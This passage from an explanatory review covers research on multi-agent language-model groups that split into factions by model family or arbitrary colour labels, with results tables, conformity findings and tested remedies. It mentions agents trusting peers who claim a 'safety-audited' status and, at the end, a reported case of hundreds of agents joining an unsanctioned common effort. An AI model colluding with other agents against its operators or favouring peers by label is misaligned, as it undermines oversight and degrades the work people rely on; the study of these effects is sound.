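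The researchers varied only what the agents were told about each other. Some groups saw no family labels, some saw the true ones, and some saw labels shuffled so that every agent had a false one. In the shuffled groups, an agent running on Qwen might read that it was a Gemma agent. The researchers also repeated the experiment with colours, such as teal and coral, in place of family names.

To detect factions, the researchers looked at what happened after one agent sent its vote to another. If agent 3 told agent 7 that it was voting for agent 5, and agent 7 voted for agent 5 in the next round, that counted as agreement. The researchers checked whether agents agreed more often with others who had the same label. They also had a program cluster the agents by these agreements alone, then compared the clusters with the labels. A group counted as factional only if it passed both tests.

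This method measures agreement, which is not always persuasion, because agent 7 might have voted for agent 5 anyway.

### Factions followed the label

The table shows how closely the clusters matched the families when all families were the same size. A score of 0 means the match was no better than chance, and 1 means it was perfect.

| Game and number of agents | No labels | True labels | Shuffled labels, compared with the label shown | Shuffled labels, compared with the actual model |
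|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader Election, 9 | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Leader Election, 12 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| Leader Election, 25 | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| Exclusion, 9 | 0.04 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| Exclusion, 12 | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.03 |
| Exclusion, 25 | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.05 |

The researchers tested 36 configurations, including groups with families of unequal size, and ran each 50 times. Of these, 24 had true or shuffled family labels and 12 had no labels. Factions appeared in all of the labelled configurations and none of the unlabelled ones.

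When the labels were false, the agents formed factions by label rather than by actual model. The actual families also passed the test in two configurations, but in both, the shuffling had put all the members of one real family under the same false label. The agents were therefore not mainly recognising and preferring a writing style like their own. In one election, an agent running on Qwen but labelled GPT withdrew its support from a candidate labelled Qwen, explaining that a Qwen representative "weakens our collective influence".

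Colours also produced factions in every configuration, so the agents did not need to know anything about a family's reputation.

### The cost of the labels

| Task and number of agents | Success, no labels | Success, true labels | Average rounds, no labels | Average rounds, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader Election, 9 | 100% | 96% | 6.9 | 9.8 |
| Leader Election, 12 | 99% | 86% | 7.2 | 10.5 |
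| Leader Election, 25 | 99% | 84% | 7.9 | 10.9 |
| Exclusion, 9 | 100% | 89% | 12.0 | 13.9 |
| Exclusion, 12 | 83% | 50% | 17.3 | 18.8 |
| Exclusion, 25 | 8% | 0% | 29.9 | 30.0 |
| Science questions, 9 | 82% | 75% | 8.4 | 11.0 |
| Science questions, 12 | 72% | 64% | 12.6 | 14.5 |

In the two games, true labels reduced the average success rate from 96 to 81 per cent. With these labels, groups took about 30 per cent more rounds and generated about 55 per cent more tokens, the small pieces of text that language models produce. The averages for success and rounds leave out Exclusion with 25 agents, which was almost impossible even without labels. The drop in success ranged from four percentage points in the smallest election to more than 30 in Exclusion with 12 agents.

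The last two rows come from a third task, in which the group elected a leader whose answer to a difficult science question became the group's answer. In one game, a Qwen agent with the right answer voted for another Qwen agent with a wrong one, because "Qwen models are usually reliable". The first agent then heard the wrong answer from two Qwen agents and adopted it, and the group submitted it.

The labels caused both the factions and the delays, but this doesn't prove that the factions caused the delays, because the labels also gave the agents something else to talk about. In 12-agent elections with true labels, about 60 per cent of messages named a family. There is still some evidence that the factions contributed to the delays. In elections with nine or 12 agents, shuffled labels produced weaker factions and shorter delays than true labels did.

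### A common goal that did not prevent division

All the agents had the same task from the start and still divided, so giving agents a common goal in their instructions is not enough to keep them together. But the goal was the same in every condition, so the experiment can't show whether agents without a common goal would have divided even more.

The goal met only part of Sherif's definition of a superordinate goal. No family could reach it alone. In a nine-agent election with three equal families, a candidate needed seven votes, and even two united families had only six. But Sherif also required that the groups strongly want the outcome. The boys at Robbers Cave were thirsty, whereas the agents were only given the goal in a prompt, which said that the process would simply end without a leader if they failed to agree.

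The common goal also left the agents something to compete for. A repaired water tank benefits every group equally, whichever one repairs it, but a leader has to come from one family or another. Under the instructions, the leader was the group's only direct channel to humans, and each agent was to use its own judgement about who should represent the group. An agent could support choosing a leader and still favor a candidate from its own family. Del Giudice and colleagues describe the games as having no stakes, but language models are trained on accounts of many elections in which parties compete for power.

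The science questions partly answer this objection. The leader's only role there was to supply the answer, and the agents still formed factions.

Factions could also form without any loyalty. Each agent had to choose two contacts and a candidate from a list of numbered strangers, and the label was often the only obvious difference between them. Voting for someone with the same label is a simple way to choose, but it leads each family to support a different candidate. A slight early preference could then grow, since Chen found that agents copy the favouritism they observe.

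Sherif expected a series of shared goals to reduce conflict gradually, but these agents had one goal and at most 30 rounds. A closer parallel would be an experiment in which agents already divided into two groups work on several tasks that neither group could complete alone, and are compared with similar agents working on separate tasks.

The experiment used only fairly small open-weight models, which anyone can download. The effect's strength depended on which models took part. In nine-agent elections with equal families and true labels, the match between clusters and labels fell from 0.53 to 0.27 when the researchers left out Gemma. The strongest commercial models might behave differently. In Chen's experiments, several of them divided points evenly when they had no biased history to copy.

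### Arbitrary labels and real differences

Agents in a live group all influence one another, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of a label on one agent. Soffer and colleagues avoided this problem by scripting the wrong answers of all seven peers. They tested arbitrary Blue and Green groups, and also the real distinction between models of the same family and GPT models.

Models that answered without reasoning adopted the wrong answer as often from peers of their own family as from peers of their own colour. They adopted it 6.9 per cent of the time from peers of another family, but 4.2 per cent of the time from peers of another colour. The arbitrary colour label therefore reduced the influence of outsiders more than the real difference in family did, but it did not increase the influence of a model's own group any more.

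Soffer and colleagues leave open whether the label produces something like self-categorization or only a shallow association between a group name and an expected answer. The wording of the prompts suggests two further explanations:

- The colour prompt mentioned only the two groups, while the family prompt told the model that it was taking part "alongside other models". This pointed to a larger category that everyone shared, which Gaertner and Dovidio would expect to reduce bias.
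- The outsiders in the family version were always GPT models. Their reputation may have given the model a reason to take their answers more seriously than those of an unknown Green group.

Neither explanation has direct support yet, and the gap between 4.2 and 6.9 per cent is small. In the faction study, colours tended to produce stronger factions than family names in Exclusion but weaker ones in Leader Election, so the study does not show that colours are generally more divisive.

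Soffer and colleagues also had one of the seven peers give the correct answer. In Solomon Asch's experiments with people, one such ally cut conformity from about 32 to 5.5 per cent. An unlabelled ally made no clear difference to the models' conformity on average.

When the wrong majority belonged to the model's own group, adding a correct ally from the other group raised conformity from 16.7 to 21.4 per cent, averaged over three kinds of group: colours, model families, and AI agents versus humans. A possible explanation from self-categorization theory is that a single outsider makes everyone else's shared membership more noticeable. In a company that mixes models from several developers, the agent that notices a mistake could easily be the outsider. The effect disappeared on average when the models reasoned before answering (8.1 per cent without the outsider and 8.0 per cent with it).

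### Tests of remedies

Hiding the labels is the simplest remedy, and it worked in all 12 of Del Giudice and colleagues' unlabelled configurations. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tested a related idea on agents that answer a question, see another agent's answer and then answer again. The prompt normally tells an agent which of the two earlier answers is its own, but they removed this information.

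Their clearest result came from a Qwen model answering medical questions. When it disagreed with its peer, it switched to the peer's answer 80 per cent of the time and kept its own 19 per cent. Without the labels, the figures were 51 and 49 per cent. With the labels, then, the model deferred too readily to its peer, which is the reverse of favouritism.

Hiding the labels also made the model less willing to accept good corrections, but this loss was smaller than the gain. The model switched from right answers to wrong ones 64 per cent less often, and from wrong answers to right ones 15 per cent less often. For example, if 100 agents with the right answer each met a peer with a wrong one, another 100 with a wrong answer each met a peer with the right one, and 80 in each group switched, 100 of the 200 would end up with the right answer. With the reported reductions, 29 of the first group and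 68 of the second would switch, leaving 139 with the right answer.

Anonymity can also hide useful information, such as which agent knows the most about medicine. Del Giudice and colleagues recommend telling agents only about abilities that matter for the task, while the program that coordinates them keeps a record of which model is which. They did not test this arrangement. Since even colours divided their agents, a label such as "chemistry specialist" might also divide them if several agents shared it.

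A designer who has to show identities can tell agents to disregard them. This worked best of the three remedies that Lei and colleagues tested. The other two were longer procedures. One had agents build the best case for each answer and then attack it. The other added two imaginary advisers, a logician and a sceptic. It came closest to mixing roles and was the least effective of the three. The researchers tested these remedies only on GPT-4o and one set of questions, so other models may respond differently.

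Labelling peers as trustworthy is riskier. When Soffer and colleagues described a majority that gave wrong answers as safety-aligned or safety-audited, without giving the model a status of its own, conformity rose from 13.3 per cent with unlabelled peers to 19.6 per cent. When they described the majority as lacking that status, conformity fell to 6.2 per cent. The models had no way to check these descriptions, so a dishonest agent could gain influence just by claiming a credential.

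Reasoning greatly reduced the effects of labels in Soffer and colleagues' experiments, but Del Giudice and colleagues' agents often reasoned at length before voting and still split into factions, even on the science questions. Reasoning can help an agent check an answer, but it may be less useful for choosing between candidates when the agent knows little about them except their labels.

None of these experiments kept the group labels and added a common team name, as Gaertner and his colleagues did with people, so it is still unknown whether recategorization or a dual identity would help divided agents cooperate.

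Agents can cooperate in ways their operators do not want. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined one such case for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 700 of some 1,200 separately run OpenAI agents joined an unsanctioned common effort. The case does not show that they cooperated because of a shared identity.
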